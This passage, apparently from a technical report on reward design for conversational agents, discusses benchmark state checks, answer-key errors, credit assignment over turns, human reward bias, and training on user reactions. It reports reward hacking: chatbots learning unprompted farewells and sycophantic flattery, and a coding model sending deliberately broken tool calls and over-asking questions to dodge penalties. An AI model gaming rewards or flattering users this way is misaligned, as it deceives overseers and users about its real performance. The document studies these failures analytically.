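Calls that are close together should have similar outcomes, and $l$ controls how quickly this influence fades with distance. An added noise term allows for mistaken ratings, so one odd verdict among many similar calls has little effect. For a new call, the model produces a score with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and converts it into a probability using the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

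$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Suppose $\mu = 2$. If the model has been trained on many similar calls and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the probability is 95% and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unusual and $\sigma^2 = 8$, the same mean gives only 75%, so the system asks. At the start, before the model had any data, the range covered every probability, so the system asked after every call. The researchers narrowed the range over the first 50 calls.

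The researchers compared four sources of reward, using workers recruited online. They trained each system on 500 dialogues, repeated the training three times and averaged the results. They then extended two of the systems to 850 dialogues. The percentages are the share of dialogues that users rated successful.

| Source of reward | Requests for feedback | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
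| User's verdict, only where it matches the objective check | Every dialogue | 85.0% | – |
| Success estimator trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | None | 89.0% | – |
| User's verdict | Every dialogue | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Reward model that asks when uncertain | About 150 in total | 91.7% | 90.9% |

In dialogues 400 to 500, the last three systems did not differ significantly. The system that required agreement needed about 700 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones. In dialogues 500 to 850, the reward model's lead over direct verdicts was significant at the 5% level. Su and colleagues attribute this lead to the noise term, which is plausible, but they did not test a version without it. The saving in feedback is clearer, since the system asked for feedback after fewer than one in five dialogues.

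The reward model made most of its mistakes on failed calls. Over the three training runs, the system relied on the model instead of asking for the user's verdict in 2,096 calls, 204 of which users considered failures. The model classified only 52% of these failures correctly, so the policy received the full 20 points for about 98 failed calls. Such errors could become more common if the policy learned to produce failures that resemble successes, because the system doesn't ask the user when the model is confident. Su and colleagues also caution that task success alone may be too simple a goal for many commercial services.

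### Checking the final database

When the agent's job is to change records, a program can check the result directly. The τ-bench reward is the product of two checks, one on the final database and one on the agent's messages:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The rest of its wording and the number of records it looks up don't affect the result.

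This kind of reward works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for the simulated customer, ran an agent on the task and revised the wording until they found no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely or never solved.

The check prevents the agent from earning reward by winning over the customer. An assistant that persuades her that a $380 flight is a bargain gets no reward if the correct outcome is a different booking. It also gets no reward for granting a refund that the rules forbid, provided that the answer key follows the rules. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact state check as a training reward because a model acting as judge can reward convincing talk that leaves the state unchanged.

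However, much of what matters to a customer isn't recorded in the database. An agent can be rude and still earn full reward. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also earn full reward after returning an item without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the rules require. Wasted time doesn't lower the reward either, because there is no penalty per turn. Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, the latest major version, reports that some models take nine times longer than others to reach similar accuracy. The state check also can't show whether the simulated customer behaves like a real one, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested on the same benchmark with human participants.

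The check on messages is weaker than the check on the database because it only looks for a matching string. A reply that listed every possible amount would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to guard against such lists and against replies that negate the right answer.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An empty response leaves the database in the same state as a polite, correct refusal, so a policy trained on such tasks could earn reward by doing nothing.

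A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), checks conditions in its telecom tasks instead of requiring an exact database state. The simulated customer has a phone with its own settings, and the agent has to explain, for example, how to turn off airplane mode. The agent succeeds if the phone is connected at the end, regardless of how the agent and customer fixed it. The program that generates the tasks also verifies that the problem persists until every step of the solution is complete, so an agent that does nothing fails. The benchmark can also check whether statements about the conversation are true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause. A designer could use such statements to penalise rudeness, but a model would probably have to judge them, and an agent might learn to do whatever that model scores highly.

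### Faults in the answer keys

An exact check gives wrong rewards when its answer key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found that errors capped the achievable score at about 70% for airline tasks and 92% for retail tasks. In one airline task, the key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. The agent therefore had to break the rules by issuing the certificate to score 1 instead of 0.

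Other keys rejected valid solutions. In one booking task, the key accepted a reservation with no checked bags but not one with three free bags, although both followed the rules and met the request. Customers' instructions were often too vague to determine a single outcome. For example, a customer with two credit cards asked to pay with "the credit card". Cuadron and colleagues found insufficient detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks.

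Correcting the tasks changed which model scored highest. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, Qwen3-Thinking 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking with 58.5%. Some of the increase may come from the more detailed instructions, which make the tasks easier, but the change in ranking shows that the faults did not affect all models equally. Such faults would do more damage in training than in testing, because the policy would learn to reproduce the answer key's mistakes.

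Later versions of the benchmark include many task fixes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and refers users to a version without them. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. According to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, it includes more than 75 task fixes and adds a banking domain with 97 tasks, in which the agent must find the rules in 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a July study of the banking tasks, used version 1.0.1, then the current version. A program, rather than a model, grades all but one of those tasks.

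In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated three domains into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still unsolvable or had a correct answer that depended on chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on six airline tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8% after they were repaired, though the repaired versions were also translated into Japanese. Errors of this size matter more as models improve. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on the repaired Japanese airline tasks, so a 10% share of invalid tasks could easily exceed the real difference between two leading models.

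Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the benchmark calculates scores. It treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical errors, retried them up to three times and dropped the attempt if the error persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty response but scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted these errors as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

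### Spreading the reward over a conversation

Some turns affect the reward at the end of a conversation far more than others. Cuadron and colleagues found that only 14 to 18% of an agent's steps in τ-bench change the database. Each extra or missing step of this kind reduced the odds of success by 55 to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup reduced them by at most about a fifth. The difference is partly due to the check itself, which examines the database, and lookups don't change the database. Lookups and questions still matter, because the agent needs them to find the right change.

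In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of distributing reward over turns. They built eight environments with simulated users, including travel planning, a guessing game and an adaptation of τ-bench. They trained models on five and tested them on all eight. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained by comparing several attempts at the same task, in this case eight. The designer must choose how to score each attempt as a whole and how much reward to give each turn within it.

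For the score of the whole conversation, Qian and colleagues compared a plain sum of the turn rewards $r_t$ with a discounted sum:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

Suppose the agent in the guessing game earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for every question before it. The undiscounted sum is 1 whether the agent guesses correctly on the third turn or the ninth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum is 0.81 for the third turn and 0.43 for the ninth.

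For individual turns, they considered four schemes. The table shows what each would give an agent that asks two questions and then guesses correctly, again with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Scheme | First question | Second question | Correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: each turn keeps its own reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized: every turn gets the same amount | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Reward-to-go: each turn also gets discounted later rewards | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
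| Exponential mapping: rewards from 0 to 1 are rescaled to 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The naive scheme made training collapse, because useful questions earned nothing. Qian and colleagues tested four combinations of the remaining options on two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with these average scores:

| Reward per turn | Score for the conversation | Larger model (8B) | Smaller model (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
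| Equalized | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Equalized | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

With equal rewards per turn, replacing the plain sum with the discounted sum added about 0.06 for both models. Changing the reward per turn made a difference of less than 0.04. Travel planning accounts for almost half of the test cases and so dominates the averages, but with equal turn rewards the discounted sum did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons across models and environments. The exception was the larger model on τ-bench, which solved 35 of 165 tasks with the plain sum and 30 with the discounted sum. Discounting also led the models to earn reward earlier in the conversation, without a penalty per turn that might have taught them to give up.

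The weak results for detailed turn rewards may be due to the particular formulas used. Exponential mapping gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same score, 0.5, because both have an immediate reward of 0. Reward-to-go gives the most credit to turns just before a success, but the decisive question may have come much earlier. Qian and colleagues conclude that useful turn rewards will probably have to be specific to each environment. Wei and colleagues used such a reward for pharmacy questions, but they needed expert conversations to identify which facts mattered.

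## Rewards based on how people react

An automatic check compares the result with a correct outcome, but many conversations, such as a chat about a bad day at work, don't have one. The designer can instead reward the agent based on how people react, either by asking them for a score or by inferring approval from what they do.

### Reward given by hand

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent and sends it reward while it acts. For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could carry and use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, which gave the task about 10,000 possible states. At any moment the trainer could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1.

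On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers gave mostly positive reward even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly, so Sophie's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. The researchers suggest two explanations, which the experiment can't separate: people wanted to encourage the robot, or they gave up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate response to it.

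Trainers also used rewards to communicate things the learning algorithm could not interpret. They could attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. This makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up, but the algorithm treated it as an evaluation of what had just happened. All but one of the trainers still taught Sophie the task. Unlike Cobot's users, they gave more feedback as the session went on, apparently because they noticed it was working.

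Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same positive bias in 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

This generosity can teach an agent not to finish. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step that looks reasonable, the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. Walking in circles for ever is then worth 100, while reaching the goal in five steps is worth about 4.9:

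$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100 \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{4} 0.99^t = \frac{1-0.99^5}{1-0.99} \approx 4.9$$

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A bonus at the goal helps only if it makes the last step worth more than 100, because the agent can still get 100 by turning back into the loop. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the loop's value to 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 3.3 at $\gamma = 0.7$. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent takes whichever action the trainer likes best at that moment. The penalty per turn in task dialogue causes the opposite error, where the agent hangs up too early.

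To test this, Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the records of each of the 19 people who had trained the car, then trained new agents on these models. With $\gamma = 1$, the agents performed as badly as the task allowed under all 19 models, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ they did so under 18. The failing agents collected more predicted reward than the agents that reached the top of the hill. But the original trainers had been teaching an agent with $\gamma = 0$, and might have rewarded a more far-sighted one differently.

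A second experiment removed this weakness. Online workers trained a robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and each worker's robot learned with one of five values of $\gamma$ throughout. The analysis covered 42 workers. Robots with $\gamma = 0$ were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than robots with $\gamma = 0.9$ ($p = 0.03$) or $\gamma = 1$ ($p = 0.0006$). Trainers tried to adapt, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ and above, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. At every value of $\gamma$, the robots that never reached the goal were the ones whose trainers were most generous with reward.

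Earlier designers had mostly avoided the problem without naming it, by using low values of $\gamma$, such as 0.75 for Sophie and 0.7 for Cobot. But a short-sighted agent needs approval for each step, so the trainer can't just reward the goal and let the agent work out the route. Knox and Stone avoided the problem another way, by sending the robot back to the start after it reached the water and letting it continue to earn reward. Finishing then no longer ended its reward, and it generally did well at every $\gamma$ below 1. This worked less well when the robot updated its estimates mainly for nearby squares, as many learning algorithms do in larger problems. The method also has no obvious equivalent in conversation, because a customer hangs up once she has her booking.

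### What deployed systems record

Commercial systems have many users but few willing trainers, so companies use the reactions that their products already record. Han and colleagues studied Meta's general chatbot, which lets people put a heart on a message. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested five signals on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor Cursor trains its model Composer on programmers' reactions. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred.

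| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval of one reply | The few users who bother to rate |
| Heart emoji | Warmth towards one reply, or a friendly goodbye | Users on about one message in a thousand, often in personal conversations |
| Choice between two replies | Which answer to the same request the user likes better | Users who happen to see a comparison and respond to it |
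| Written feedback | What was wrong with a reply | Users with a complaint and the patience to describe it |
| Another message within ten minutes | Whether the user carried on | Everyone in the conversation |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Whether the last reply fell short | Users who try to correct the agent instead of leaving |
| Edit kept | Whether the agent's code stays in the project | Every programmer who received an edit |
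| Return visit | Whether the user was still active days later | Every user, but once per person and not per reply |

Follow-up messages, kept edits and return visits are implicit feedback. They cover far more people than ratings do, but someone has to interpret them. A user may send a follow-up because a reply was fascinating or because it was wrong, and a programmer may keep an edit without reading it.

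Follow-up messages contain the most detail. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption needed to learn from them. Let $R_u(y)$ be how satisfied user $u$ is with reply $y$, which nobody can observe directly. If the user steps in with feedback between reply $y_{t-1}$ and reply $y_t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(y_t) - R_u(y_{t-1}) \mid \text{the user gave feedback}\right] > 0$$

People intervene to get a better result, and on average they do. This may not hold in a single conversation, because the model may misunderstand the correction, the user may change her mind, or the message may not be a correction. For example, a customer who books a flight and then asks for a hotel is moving on to the next task. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) handles some of these cases, because its training signal is close to zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the reply.

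An agent can also learn different things from what people do and what they say. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on shoppers' behaviour substantially improved the agent's recommendations, while training on their remarks during the conversation made it much better at handling objections and changes in preference.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. People whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

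The researchers took this as support for choosing hearts. The regression allowed for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. But people who like a product will both leave hearts and come back to it, so the regression doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. If the share means hearts per message, raising it from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest gain in the study, would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts were the cause.

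The training had four stages:

1. The researchers collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They included enough hearted replies to make up 10% of the set, because the reward model would otherwise have had few examples to learn from.
2. They trained a small language model to predict the probability $\hat{p}$ that a reply gets a heart. With $y = 1$ for a heart and $y = 0$ for none, training minimised $-[y \log \hat{p} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p})]$, which is largest for confident mistakes.
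3. They trained a much larger chat model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. The training also included a KL penalty.
4. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts per version. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and only the weight on hearts differed.

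The reward model looked good before the third stage. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation shows that the reward model could rank ordinary chatbots, but is little evidence that its scores would still track hearts for a chatbot that had learned to score well on it. The researchers had also noticed that the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

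| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the reward model's score for hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's gain and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but the test assigned whole users to a version, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The true intervals are therefore wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

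Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret. They come from a reward model that learned from paid raters' comparisons, and only differences between its scores have a meaning. Under the standard model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the published scores are on this scale, the drop of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss. The moderate version's loss is small, since raters would prefer the baseline's reply 52% of the time.

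The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end the conversation. One sample reply to a user's greeting included a hello, a remark that it was nice chatting, and a wish for a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version responded with a goodbye turn after turn.

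This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. Farewells received high reward because people often leave a heart on the last message as a friendly way to end the chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. In many of those chats, a satisfied user was about to leave, which explained both the farewell and the heart. The policy could produce a farewell even when the user was not satisfied, and the reward model still scored it highly.

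The training did not penalize an early goodbye, because the reward model scored one reply at a time. Knox and Stone's agents, by contrast, avoided ending an episode because they would have lost future reward. The three reward models also scored replies to separate sets of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the farewells that the hearts model rewarded. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that are also helpful, which is one of several possible constraints.

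But the farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Farewells without the word "bye" would add to this, but most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was an improvement than whether an unprompted goodbye was. The researchers reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, although the rate of "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate one.

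### Another Meta team's decision

Nie and colleagues, whose characters are meant for entertainment and company, decided against training directly on such signals. They had built models to predict thumbs-up and whether the user would carry on, and these ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as their main reward model did. The predictors had several faults that a policy could exploit:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
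- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favoured flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, have very different ratios of positive to negative ratings. The predictor could score the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.
- It also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest reply had not caused.

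The first two faults match what Han and colleagues saw in their chatbot, which asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often.

A failed release made the team more cautious. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. A version trained on users' conversations rated the twelfth chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but a version trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, the share of days on which people used the product barely changed (+0.05%), and active people used it 2.9% less. The chatbot had also begun to overuse emoji.

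The team concluded that training had pushed the policy into kinds of replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and uses the predictors of user reactions only as an extra score when picking good replies for the policy to imitate. Later versions gained users' attention again, though the team had also changed its instructions to annotators and its data mix.

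One of its experiments suggests that the reward may not cause every unwanted behavior. The researchers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model saw them, so using emoji could not raise the reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

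Even the live tests measure how people react. Across the post-launch releases, the best results were 8.8% more days of use and 19.4% more use among active people. These figures show that people spent more time with the characters, but not whether they benefited.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback when making the update and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

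In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames the weakening of its main reward signal on several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI believes that combining them caused the harm.

For example, suppose the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, while user ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.2 and another change favours it by 0.15. The candid answer still scores higher if only one change is made, by 0.1 with the ratings or 0.15 with the other change. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05, and training makes it more common. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

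OpenAI's explanation is plausible but rests on its own early assessment. Neither post compares versions of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. The company also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

The checks before release did not catch the sycophancy. The offline tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured it. The small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead, which it later called the wrong decision. The live test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and if people reward flattery when they train a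 model, they will probably also do so when they test it.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, block a release even when live tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates early;
- revise how it uses feedback, with heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

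OpenAI kept using people's reactions. According to Schechner and colleagues, people involved in training GPT-4o attributed much of its popularity to the side-by-side comparisons, which the company used in a method called "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman nevertheless told staff to improve ChatGPT by making better use of user signals. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

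### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers' reactions can give a company more reliable feedback than a heart emoji, because programmers usually find out whether the code works. Cursor also trains on these reactions much faster than a typical chatbot developer does. Jackson and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version of its Composer model, converts people's responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

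The speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and needs large batches. Older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

In live tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post doesn't include starting levels or confidence intervals. The first two measures also resemble what the company trains on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

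Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, for example to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1. If the chance of success is 30%, an honest attempt is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

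A broken call received no reward or penalty, which was better than the −0.4 for an honest attempt. Training kept making honest attempts at such tasks less likely without discouraging broken calls, so broken calls took up a growing share. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, with a reward of −1, which is worse than the expected reward for an attempt with any chance of success.

The second hack was harder to see because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good programmer also asks when a request is unclear but eventually has to write the code, and the reward function never made editing more attractive than asking another question. The rate of edits fell sharply. Cursor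 noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

Meta's thumbs-up predictor undervalued clarifying questions, and Cursor's reward overvalued them. A question's value depends on what happens next, which neither reward captured.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any fault in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will not put up with cheating. Each attempted hack therefore becomes a bug report that the company can use to improve training.

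The argument has some force for Composer. A simulated programmer may accept code that a real one would delete, and training with real programmers removes that error. Real programmers can also often check the result, since it is hard to mislead them about whether code runs. A company that releases a new version every few hours can also correct a bad reward function soon after discovering the problem.

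Cursor's own two examples fit the argument less well. Programmers presumably disliked the broken calls, but the company was discarding those examples, so their dislike never affected the reward. In the second case, users' reactions were part of a system that kept rewarding Composer for asking too many questions. People discovered that hack from a chart of how often Composer edited code, because they knew how often it should. The same kind of chart would work in a simulation.

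Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true by definition, and reward hacking is a problem only when the condition fails. Using real users avoids errors in simulating people, but the formula that turns their behaviour into a number can still be wrong.

Outside programming, real users have sometimes approved of the hack. Hearts on Meta's chatbot went up by 28% in the version that said goodbye for no reason, and the people who tested OpenAI's flattering update seemed to like it. These users gave real approval to something the designers did not want, and an agent that learned to manipulate the most susceptible users would do well in the same tests. Nie and colleagues' twelfth chatbot supports the argument better, because people's behaviour in the live test showed that the reward model was wrong. The test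 could catch the error because it measured something other than the score used in training.

The protection users provide therefore depends on what they can notice and how soon. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough for a user to discover that a program crashes, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and the edit counts as kept until someone finds it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the programmer will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But a finished result is longer, and a programmer who returns after several hours may read less of it.

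## Rewards when the agent's actions change the person

People's reactions within an hour are weak evidence of how an agent affects them over weeks. Too many reminders can make people stop responding, so a reminder that helps now can make later ones less effective. A news feed can even change what its readers want, and the same article then produces a different reward.

### A penalty for too many prompts

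Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. An electric toothbrush records how they brush, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging prompt to their phone. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a prompt never makes the next brushing worse. An agent rewarded only for the next brushing would therefore have no reason to withhold a prompt, and people might learn to ignore the prompts.

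An agent with a long horizon could in principle learn how people tire, but the researchers expected too little data for that, with only 140 noisy observations per person over 70 days. They instead chose a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm with a one-step horizon that considers the current situation and the immediate reward, and built the delayed harm into the reward by hand.

The designers' real target is brushing quality:

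$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

$B$ is the number of seconds spent brushing and $P$ the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 keeps the algorithm from gaining by making people brush too long. The reward used in training is $R = Q - C$. The cost $C$ is 0 if the algorithm sends no prompt. If it sends one, the cost is

$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{B} > 111]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

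Here $\bar{B}$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week and $\bar{A}$ is the share of occasions on which she got a prompt, both weighted toward recent days. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. For people who already brush well, the penalty starts at about one prompt for every two occasions, because the designers expected them to get annoyed sooner. It applies to everyone at about four prompts for every five occasions.

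The researchers planned to set both weights, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, to 100. Take someone with an average quality of 120 who has recently had a prompt 60% of the time. Another prompt costs 100 points, but it can add at most 60 to her average because of the cap, so it is never worth sending. The cost stands in for a calculation that an agent with a long horizon would make. Such an agent would send a prompt only if the immediate gain exceeded the loss in future value:

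$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{prompt}] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{none}] > \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid \text{none}] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid \text{prompt}]$$

$V(s')$ is the most reward the agent can expect from the next state on. A bandit sets the right-hand side to zero, and $C$ replaces that zero with a rough estimate.

To choose the weights, the researchers built a simulator from the brushing records of 13 people. None of them had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how much a prompt helps and how people tire of prompts. Whenever a simulated person met one of the two conditions in the cost formula, prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect for a week. The researchers simulated trials with 72 people for many pairs of weights and compared total brushing quality, on average and for the person at the 25th percentile. Using no cost gave the worst result in every comparison. The best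 weights were larger when fatigue was stronger, and with mild fatigue the best value of $\xi_1$ was 0.

An agent can therefore do better on the real target when it trains on a different reward. But the simulated people tired at exactly the thresholds in the penalty formula, which biased the test in the penalty's favour. The test shows that the penalty helps if people tire the way the designers assumed.

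### The Oralytics trial

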